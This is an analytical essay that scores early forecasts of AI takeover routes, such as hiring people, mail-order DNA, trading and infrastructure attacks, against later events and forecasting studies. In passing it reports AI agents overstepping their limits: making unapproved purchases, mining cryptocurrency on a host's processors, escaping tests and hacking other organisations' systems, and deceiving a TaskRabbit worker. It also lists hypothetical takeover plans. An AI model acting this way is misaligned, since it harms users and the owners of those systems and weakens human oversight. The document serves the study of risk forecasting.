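| Access given willingly | 2014 | Before 2014 | 2023 | In use; unsanctioned use in 2025 | Unwanted purchases and deleted email; families allege far worse |

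Robots stand out in the last column. Like the drones, self-driving cars have killed people, including a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, while a safety driver was at the wheel.

The harm listed for hired people does not include the dismissal reported in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), because people at Andon Labs had final authority over it.

### The lags

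In a 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could pay a helper, and 17 years later GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to open an account for it. The same chapter forecast laboratory work, and Coscientist ran chemical reactions, also 17 years later. The lag between forecast and event was 19 years for trading and nine for people willingly giving an AI access. For infrastructure, it was four years if acting with the owner's permission counts, and 12 if the AI has to attack.

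The cluster of long lags mostly reflects one event rather than a general pattern. General-purpose language models became good enough to use tools in about 2023, and hiring, laboratory work and access to accounts all changed within months of each other. These three cases are therefore closer to one observation than to three. To date them correctly in 2006, a forecaster had to know when such models would arrive. Knowing a lot about laboratories or freelance work would have helped much less.

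Several of the dates are judgements:

- GPT-4's researchers did its clicking and rescued its plan. A stricter judge might wait until April 2026, when an AI manager in San Francisco began hiring shop staff, which makes the lag 20 years.
- The robot Adam was choosing and running its own yeast experiments by 2009. Counting it would cut the laboratory lag to three years. The table uses Coscientist because Adam's equipment was built for one kind of question.
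- Specialised trading programs made money long before 2006, so on a generous reading markets had no lag at all. The table uses the year in which general language models began to trade in live public contests.
- The 2005 date for robots refers to the desert race that five driverless vehicles finished. If the AI has to be a language model, the date becomes 2022.

The proposal dates are also uncertain. In the published version of his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky treated stock trading as a common idea in popular futurism, so someone must have proposed it before he did.

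The time from a demonstration to ordinary use varied widely. Agents went from the TaskRabbit test to buying groceries for paying customers in about two years. Driverless vehicles took 15 years to get from the desert race to a public service in the suburbs of Phoenix. Remote laboratories were still not in ordinary use after three years. Driverless cars took longer than grocery agents because they have to avoid rare accidents that can kill somebody, while a mistaken grocery order costs little and an existing business does the physical work. People who predict quick adoption from an impressive demonstration may be right about tasks like ordering groceries but wrong by a decade about tasks like driving.

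### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster says "70%" about a hundred events, roughly 70 of them should happen. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since anyone can achieve it by saying "50%" about a long series of coin tosses.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average over all forecasts of

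(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

To score a forecast this way, a judge needs a probability, a deadline and a test of success. Most of the early statements lack at least two. In the 2014 discussion that followed Grace's request, the participants couldn't agree on what they were forecasting. One of them asked when an AI would count as having taken over the world. The answer was when it could divert all of the world's production to making paperclips; getting paperclips subsidised would not be enough. Another participant proposed a threshold of capturing about 25% of the world's economic output every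 year, and worked out that the AI would then directly employ one person in four.

Grace's request was part of a research plan that didn't call for dates or probabilities either. In *Concrete AI paths to influence*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggested collecting ideas, investigating their plausibility, checking that none was hazardous to publish, writing them up, and discussing overall lessons. They also specified an AI able to outperform humans "in any cognitive economic role", and the AI shopkeepers that lose money suggest that this condition still doesn't hold. Leaving out forecasts is defensible, because Grace and Muehlhauser mainly wanted to help people prevent such scenarios, which doesn't require estimating when they would happen. But without dates or probabilities, nobody can say whether the contributors were overconfident.

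One older forecast is much closer to scoreable. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would occur between 2003 and 2015, and gave nanotechnology a chance of more than 70% of driving humanity extinct. The post doesn't make clear whether the percentage had the same deadline. If it did, his Brier score is at least 0.7² = 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. He was about 20, and he later disowned what he had written before 2002. One bad forecast is weak evidence about anyone's calibration. The warnings of 2006 told a similar story but can't fail in this way, because they gave no deadline.

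Sceptics also rarely made forecasts that could be scored. Colin Allen and colleagues, quoted in a footnote to Yudkowsky's chapter, were an exception. They wrote in 2006 that it was "a safe bet" that the disaster in the *Terminator* films would not happen by 2029, or the one in *The Matrix* by 2199. Both forecasts have deadlines, and the films make it fairly clear what would count as a miss. If "a safe bet" means 99% and the first forecast proves right, it will receive a Brier score of 0.0001 in about three years.

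### How wording decides the verdict

Suppose an advocate of the early warnings gives each of the five original routes a 90% chance of coming true, and a sceptic gives each of them 5%. These numbers are invented, but the outcomes below come from the record. If the question is whether AI will use the route outside a test, four routes qualify. The advocate's score is

(4 × 0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 5 = 0.17,

and the sceptic's is

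(4 × 0.95² + 0.05²) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.72.

The advocate easily outscores the sceptic. If the question is instead whether the route will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2026, the sceptic wins by even more with the same probabilities.

| Question about each route | Routes that qualify | Advocate's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI use it outside a test? | 4 of 5 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Will AI use it against the wishes of those who run the system? | 3 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
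| Will AI cause a catastrophe through it? | 0 of 5 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |

The middle question is the most sensitive to how its cases are classified. The three cases are Fowler's eggs, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's processors, and the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin. If a judge decides that the Waymo case was an ordinary malfunction and removes it, the scores become 0.49 for the advocate and 0.36 for the sceptic, and the sceptic wins.

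Somebody who gave 90% to ordinary use and 5% to catastrophe would have matched the better score on both questions, and a person could consistently have held both beliefs in 2006. Much of the early argument sounded like a disagreement because advocates were defending the claim that software could act on the world, while sceptics were attacking the claim that it would destroy the world, and neither side always said which claim it meant. The deadline also matters, because a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 could still come true.

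Five routes are also far too few to test calibration. The advocate said 90% and 80% happened, but with five events the closest possible results to 90% were 80% and 100%.

### People went first, and mostly stayed

People used every route before AI did. They hired strangers online, ordered genes, crashed share prices, flew armed drones and blacked out part of Ukraine. One of the 2014 sceptics in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* expected this, at least for computers, and suspected that people would launch a number of devastating cyberattacks and wars before any general AI could. That was a good forecast, though it lacked a date. It offers little reassurance about AI, because an AI system doesn't have to invent routes that people have already built and left open.

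Most routes also still involved people after AI arrived. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes his company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Fortune points out that they still employ humans for the physical work. Technicians at Ginkgo corrected the solutions that were spoiling GPT-5's experiments, and remote staff assist Waymo's cars. The early writers had expected such helpers to be tricked, but most were employees who knew what they were working with.

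Having a person involved doesn't guarantee a useful check. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces the agent's explanation that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart that Smith then checked out. Smith apparently performed the confirmation step himself, which Fowler's agent had skipped.

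The obstacles were often different from the ones people had predicted. Writers worried about how an AI would find human helpers, but thousands of people applied, and the agents had trouble earning enough to pay them. Opening an account seemed to be the hard part of making money. Cryptocurrency then let programs hold funds without a bank, but the agents lost the funds by overtrading. In the DNA scenario, protein folding seemed to be the main scientific barrier, and DeepMind largely removed it in 2020. The remaining obstacles are laboratory testing, suppliers' checks on their customers, and the need for machines that nobody can build. The human guard who was expected to keep an AI isolated never became an obstacle, because companies connected their systems to the internet themselves.

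### What advocates and sceptics got right

Most people in 2014 were right about some things and wrong about others, sometimes in the same comment. One contributor who tried to keep the scenarios realistic sensibly suggested that an AI could earn money on freelance sites, rent computing power, and move funds more easily if Bitcoin succeeded. But the same person thought an AI would be "by it's very existence" a solution to the problem of controlling robots, so it could operate any robot it could build. In fact, language models could write essays years before one could reliably control a robot to pick up a pot.

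A sceptic in the same discussion argued that high-frequency trading was a competitive business in which an AI would have to pay for fast connections like everyone else, and that even with the whole market it would make only a billion or two a year. The point about competition has held up well, but successful trading firms now earn far more than the sceptic's estimate. The sceptic also found it "absolutely ludicrous" that people offered less argument for an AI cracking protein folding than for its finding a DNA laboratory. That complaint was fair, though the problem of predicting protein structures was solved six years later.

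Advocates were right about their main point, that software doesn't need a body to get physical things done. They were also right that people would take orders from software, and some foresaw that commercial pressure would defeat any plan to keep AI confined. The weakest step in their argument is still nanotechnology. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post, says that casual talk of it "sets off every crackpot alarm I have", but admits that it might all be true. Yudkowsky kept using it, and according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a version with microscopic machines resembling bacteria became his "lower bound" for how an AI might kill everyone. His claim is about an AI far more capable than today's, so the record can't refute it, but nothing since 2006 has made this step look easier.

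He also considered the comparison of AI with a human genius much too modest, but for the first twenty years it was, if anything, too flattering. The AI managers of 2026 are energetic but forget things like the attendance policy, as a new employee might.

Sceptics were right that authority depends on institutions and that breaking a machine is much easier than running it. They were less accurate about human behaviour. The sceptic who expected cyberwars to come first also called the idea of an AI becoming a skilled manipulator "already too far-fetched for me to take seriously", but AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversations. The sceptics' biggest mistake was to assume that sensible people would withhold access. Most advocates assumed the same, or at least focused on how an AI would escape.

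### Hindsight and selection

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Yudkowsky warned in his chapter that technological revolutions usually give little notice to people living at the time, "whatever was said afterwards in hindsight". The same caution applies to his own correct forecasts. When Semafor reported on RentAHuman, it correctly noted that AI safety activists had often warned that agents could pay humans to work for them. Semafor had no reason to mention the warnings that did not come true, and a reader who sees only the successful ones will think the activists had remarkable foresight.

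Choosing five routes in 2026 creates a similar problem, because it favours subjects on which there is now something to report. The tally of 33 suggestions from 2014 offers a partial check, since the contributors didn't know what would happen. It lends the advocates some support. The most popular method by far was getting people to help, with 26 mentions, and AI systems now do this routinely. The second, with 12, was breaking into computers, which isn't one of the five routes, so scoring only those routes leaves out one of the contributors' better ideas. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. An agent in Australia exploited a flaw in a live booking system after its user asked for a place in a full gym class, according to TechSpot's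 *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026).

The broad categories in this tally make the suggestions look more accurate than they were. Most of the suggestions came true within 12 years when judged by category, but hardly any did when judged as specific plans. "Persuading, hiring, deceiving or threatening people" covers so much that it would have been very surprising if no AI had ever done any of it. The actual plans were much narrower. In one, an AI would found a country and run it so well that everybody wanted to join. In another, an AI would cure cancer with an infectious drug that secretly sterilised people, and in a third, an AI would upload human minds and switch them off. No AI is known to have done any of these.

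The bias is the opposite for infrastructure. Ranking the dangers in 2014 by how often contributors mentioned them would have put it last. It gets much more attention now because people have since attacked power and water systems.

The tally can't correct for ideas that people withheld. One contributor claimed to have "numerous concrete ideas" for obtaining resources by fraud and hacking, but refused to give details because terrorists could use them. Grace and Muehlhauser likewise told researchers to watch out for suggestions that were destructive, non-obvious and feasible without a superintelligence. This advice was responsible, but it means that a published list would tend to lack the plans that an ordinary AI system or criminal could carry out soonest.

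## What other forecasting records add

Some later forecasters, unlike most early writers on AI, gave both dates and probabilities, which makes their errors easier to measure. They underestimated how well AI models would do on tests and overestimated what beginners would achieve with those models in a laboratory.

### A tournament with deadlines

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well would agree about the more distant future.

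Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion, although they had an incentive to share their best arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

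Nobody can score those two numbers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
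| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. But the four misses are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four results.

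The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but they removed about 10,000. Two technologies are too few to establish that software tends to arrive earlier than forecast and equipment later, though several of the routes in this report suggest it. Solar panels also became cheaper much faster than most official forecasts in the 2010s predicted.

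Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

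The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks, so the results of the tournament as a whole don't support either the more worried or the less worried participants. The experts were more worried and did better on the AI questions, but someone who correctly predicts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about its dangers.

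The next large group of answers is due in 2030. In one of the forecasts, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Leaving the definition to one philosopher is arbitrary, but it avoids the kind of argument the LessWrong contributors had in 2014 about what would count as taking over the world.

### Matching the virologists

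The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The tournament's organisers later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected it after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

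SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before the test's makers checked. The forecasters were therefore at least partly predicting something that was already happening, although beating individual experts is easier than matching the best team.

Forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were instead too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three central tasks, but 5.2% did. Respondents expected 12% of those without AI to succeed, and 6.6% did. So they underestimated how hard the work is for beginners and overestimated how much the AI would help.

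Virologists made the worst predictions, at 40% with AI and 30% without, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The two studies also give reason to doubt conditional forecasts. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. That condition was later met, but when Parry and colleagues asked their respondents about 2028, before showing them the trial's results, the median answer was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The event in the second survey was slightly broader, which if anything should have raised the estimate. Either the first panel overestimated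 how much the condition would matter, or the second gave it too little weight.

### Scoring older futurists

Experiments with deadlines of a few years can't show whether anyone can forecast 30 or 50 years ahead. Karnofsky had a stake in this question because critics of his AI forecasts often said that past futurists had been hopeless. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers who also made many predictions in essays and interviews. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right.

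Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the fiction. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column gives a stricter count than Karnofsky's, with every ambiguous result or near miss counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
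| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Isaac Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and a crewed expedition would be in planning. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" as forecasters. Karnofsky thought Asimov looked impressive and Heinlein looked bad. On predictions that Arb considered difficult, Heinlein was right once and wrong 16 times.

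In September 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment of a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Judging predictions as written, he rated Ray Kurzweil 7% accurate, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. He couldn't score most of the others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

Luu accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up in the futurists' favour. Arb had marked as correct some passages that Luu wouldn't have counted as predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would make sport boring. Vague statements are easier to fulfil than precise ones, so Luu thought the futurists' success rate was weak evidence about how precise forecasts of AI would turn out. He also argued that when a model's result depends mostly on one guessed number, expressing it as a percentage, as Karnofsky did,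 makes it look better supported than it is.

Luu's objections to the scoring are mostly convincing. Kurzweil's case shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the rules. His admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, an earlier review of his ten-year predictions found about as many true or nearly true as false, and Luu's figure is 7%. Luu was less obviously right about AI. He suspected Karnofsky of leaning towards early dates, but Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at only a little over 10%, which now looks cautious.

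AI models can apply the same rules more cheaply, but doing so still requires judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested a model on one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Spicer matched ten of the predictions it extracted with Arb's, and seven of those received the same score. The model was generally stricter than Arb. Spicer considered Brier scores unsuitable for statements this vague.

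Luu found that accurate predictors knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. The difference is less clear than he suggests, because he picked the accurate predictors from memory, as he admits, and the virologists' guesses about the novices show that deep knowledge isn't always enough. One of his accurate predictors, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against dramatic change. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, that method produces a good record but can't be used to predict surprising developments.

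### Long stories and many routes

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

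Yudkowsky warned readers about this error when he told his mail-order story. If each of the story's five steps had an 80% chance of working, an invented figure, the chance of all five working would be only 33%. A reader who finds each step plausible may still believe the whole story.

People also make the reverse mistake of underrating an outcome that can happen in several ways. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured beads from a bag. Most preferred drawing seven red beads in a row from a bag that was 90% red to drawing one from a bag that was half red, although the chance of seven in a row is

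0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red bead in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that chance is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

A sceptic can make this second mistake by refuting one scenario and considering the matter closed. Suppose there are five routes to some outcome, each with a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. Any one of them will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is

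1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) disagreed with critics who said that AI risk depends on one long chain of events. He argued that blocking one pathway would leave others open, and later listed many of them. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) noted that an AI might need superhuman ability in only one dangerous field, such as cyberwarfare. He also noted that its owners might release it for profit or under pressure from competitors, or officially keep it as an adviser but never dare to overrule it. His point about profit and competition describes what AI companies did five years later better than most earlier writing on confining AI in boxes.

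Multiplying probabilities can produce either a low or a high estimate of risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions together, with Nate Soares, who thinks many things have to go right to avoid it. Carlsmith multiplied six estimates in 2021 and got about 5% by 2070, though he later raised this to more than 10%. If survival instead requires five precautions, each with an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety or catastrophe requires many conditions.

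#### When the routes share a condition

The 67% depends on independence, which is rarely a safe assumption. Suppose all five routes need an AI that can carry out plans reliably for weeks. There is a 40% chance that such an AI will exist, and if it does, each route works half the time. Each route still has a 20% chance of working, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But the chance that at least one works is now

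0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%.

When routes depend on a shared condition, the failure of one makes the others less likely to succeed, which would not happen if they were independent. In this example, one failure lowers the chance that the shared condition holds from 40% to 25%, and the chance for each remaining route from 20% to 12.5%. After three failures, each remaining route has a chance of about 4%. A sceptic who refutes one story may therefore also weaken the others, if the reason it fails applies to them too.

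But if the shared condition comes true, the probability rises from 39% to 97%. Something like this happened around 2023, when several routes opened within months of each other. A list giving each route its own probability would not have shown that they might open together.

*Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which together make a catastrophe more likely than any one of them does. This holds even if the risks are not fully independent, but the combined probability may then be lower. The paper also says that a race to build AI would push safety aside, weakening protection against several of the risks at once.

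### Putting numbers on the steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most careful recent attempts to attach probabilities to a threat model. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates the yearly damage as roughly

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

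In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers each try five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would triple to $300 million.

The researchers first estimated each number without AI, then asked how it would change if AI reached a given score on a hacking test. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the models, and language models acting as experts gave estimates more widely. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about how many people would attack, how often, and with what damage than about whether an attack would succeed. This makes it harder to judge danger from a capability test, which bears most directly on the chance of success.

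Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They publish the figures so that experts can find the particular number they disagree about. This seems a good reason to publish figures on cybercrime, because insurers, police and companies have records of attacks that could be used to correct them.

Records are much sparser in biology. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The yearly average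 is useful for comparing budgets, but most years would have no such deaths and a rare one might have millions.

Forecasts of extinction have no track record. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* divides the risk into four component probabilities, but states that no expert estimates of them exist and that its own are rough guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* notes that there is no standard method for such a calculation. In a large survey of AI researchers, estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%.

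Language models agree with each other far more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Many of these models learned from the same text, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their answers.

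In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability of extinction. They ask for separate evidence that a first failure would happen, that it would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that people could not recover. By this standard, showing that AI can cause serious harm does not show that it can cause extinction, because people live in many places and some might recover. This is a sound way to examine an argument, but it is less help to an official dividing a budget between pandemics and cyberattacks, who will be using rough probabilities even if nobody writes them down.

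### Writing threat models that people can check

Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by dating every step of a threat model, not just the last. If Yudkowsky had dated each of his five steps in 2006, readers could have confirmed the one about proteins in the early 2020s and noted that the molecular machines were late. A single date for the final outcome is easier to postpone. Luu reports that in 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, and that by 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029.

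The tournament's participants were inaccurate about AI even though their forecasts had dates, but the dates made the error visible within three years, early enough to revise other forecasts that relied on the same assumption. Since individuals couldn't beat the trend line, it also makes sense for forecasters to write the trend's prediction beside their own and explain any difference.

Capability, access and motive need separate estimates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks when AI helped them. A forecast that AI would "help amateurs with biology" could therefore be judged right by that study and wrong by the laboratory trial. Neither result shows how many people want to start an epidemic. Scientific American similarly attributes the failure of some of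 Asimov's 1964 predictions to a lack of will, not technology. For example, he expected large solar power stations in deserts, but political and economic obstacles delayed them.

Multiplying separate estimates as though they were unrelated can mislead. For example, better AI might double both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for every estimate at the same level of AI ability.

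Each grade on this report's scale could also have its own early sign. For mail-order DNA, a sign of "demonstrated" would be a published test in which an agent chose a supplier, paid, and had a harmless sequence delivered without a person handling any step. For "in use", the sign might be a supplier reporting regular orders from customers' agents, and for unsanctioned use, a report of an order that the account's owner had not approved. These signs are more informative than a test score because they include the supplier's response.

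Evidence is mixed on whether early signs settle disagreements. Of the 65 respondents who answered Parry and colleagues again after learning the results of the novice trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but by then they had seen each other's answers too. Another project paired people who were worried about AI with people who weren't, and looked for questions answerable by 2030 that might bring their views closer. Among typical pairs, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points. Disagreements about the end of the century may depend on things that no early sign will reveal.

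Dismissals should be recorded in the same way as warnings. The superforecasters dismissed the mathematics gold medal by giving it a 2.3% chance, and because their forecast had a number and a date, anyone can see how badly it did. When somebody merely calls an idea far-fetched, readers usually forget the dismissal. But counting how often dismissals are right isn't enough, because most unlikely disasters don't happen in any given year. A person who gives each of 100 disasters a 1% chance should expect one of them to occur, and that one error may matter more than all the correct dismissals.

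### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can seem wrong because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and only minor failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired.

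Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* opened with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". They didn't, largely because of better varieties of wheat and rice, which plant breeders had begun developing long before the book. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famine, because he had said that no programme could. Luu recounts that Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" and later denied having made any predictions.

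A forecaster can prepare for this problem by giving one probability with the defence and another without it, as the experts in the virology study did. They put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Readers can later check which forecast applies. The second still did not apply in December 2026, because American screening rules were not yet fully in force and would not cover every buyer. It would be premature to credit the rules with the absence of an epidemic.

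A few years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence either way, because the chance of going ten years without one is about 88% at the higher risk and 96% at the lower one. Testing DNA screening directly is more informative. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. If nobody had carried out an attack with mail-order DNA by then, screening was probably not the main reason.

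There is little evidence that the early warnings about AI prevented what they described. Companies connected their models to the internet despite years of debate about confining AI to isolated computers, and DNA screening began because people worried about human terrorists, not AI. The warnings may have contributed more to the tests that AI companies now run before releasing a model. Those tests have probably stopped some misuse, but nobody knows how much.

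Warnings can also make a danger worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that publishing its results might draw attention to what AI can do for untrained people, but defends publication because it gives others time to design safeguards. Warnings about AI itself may have had a much larger effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.
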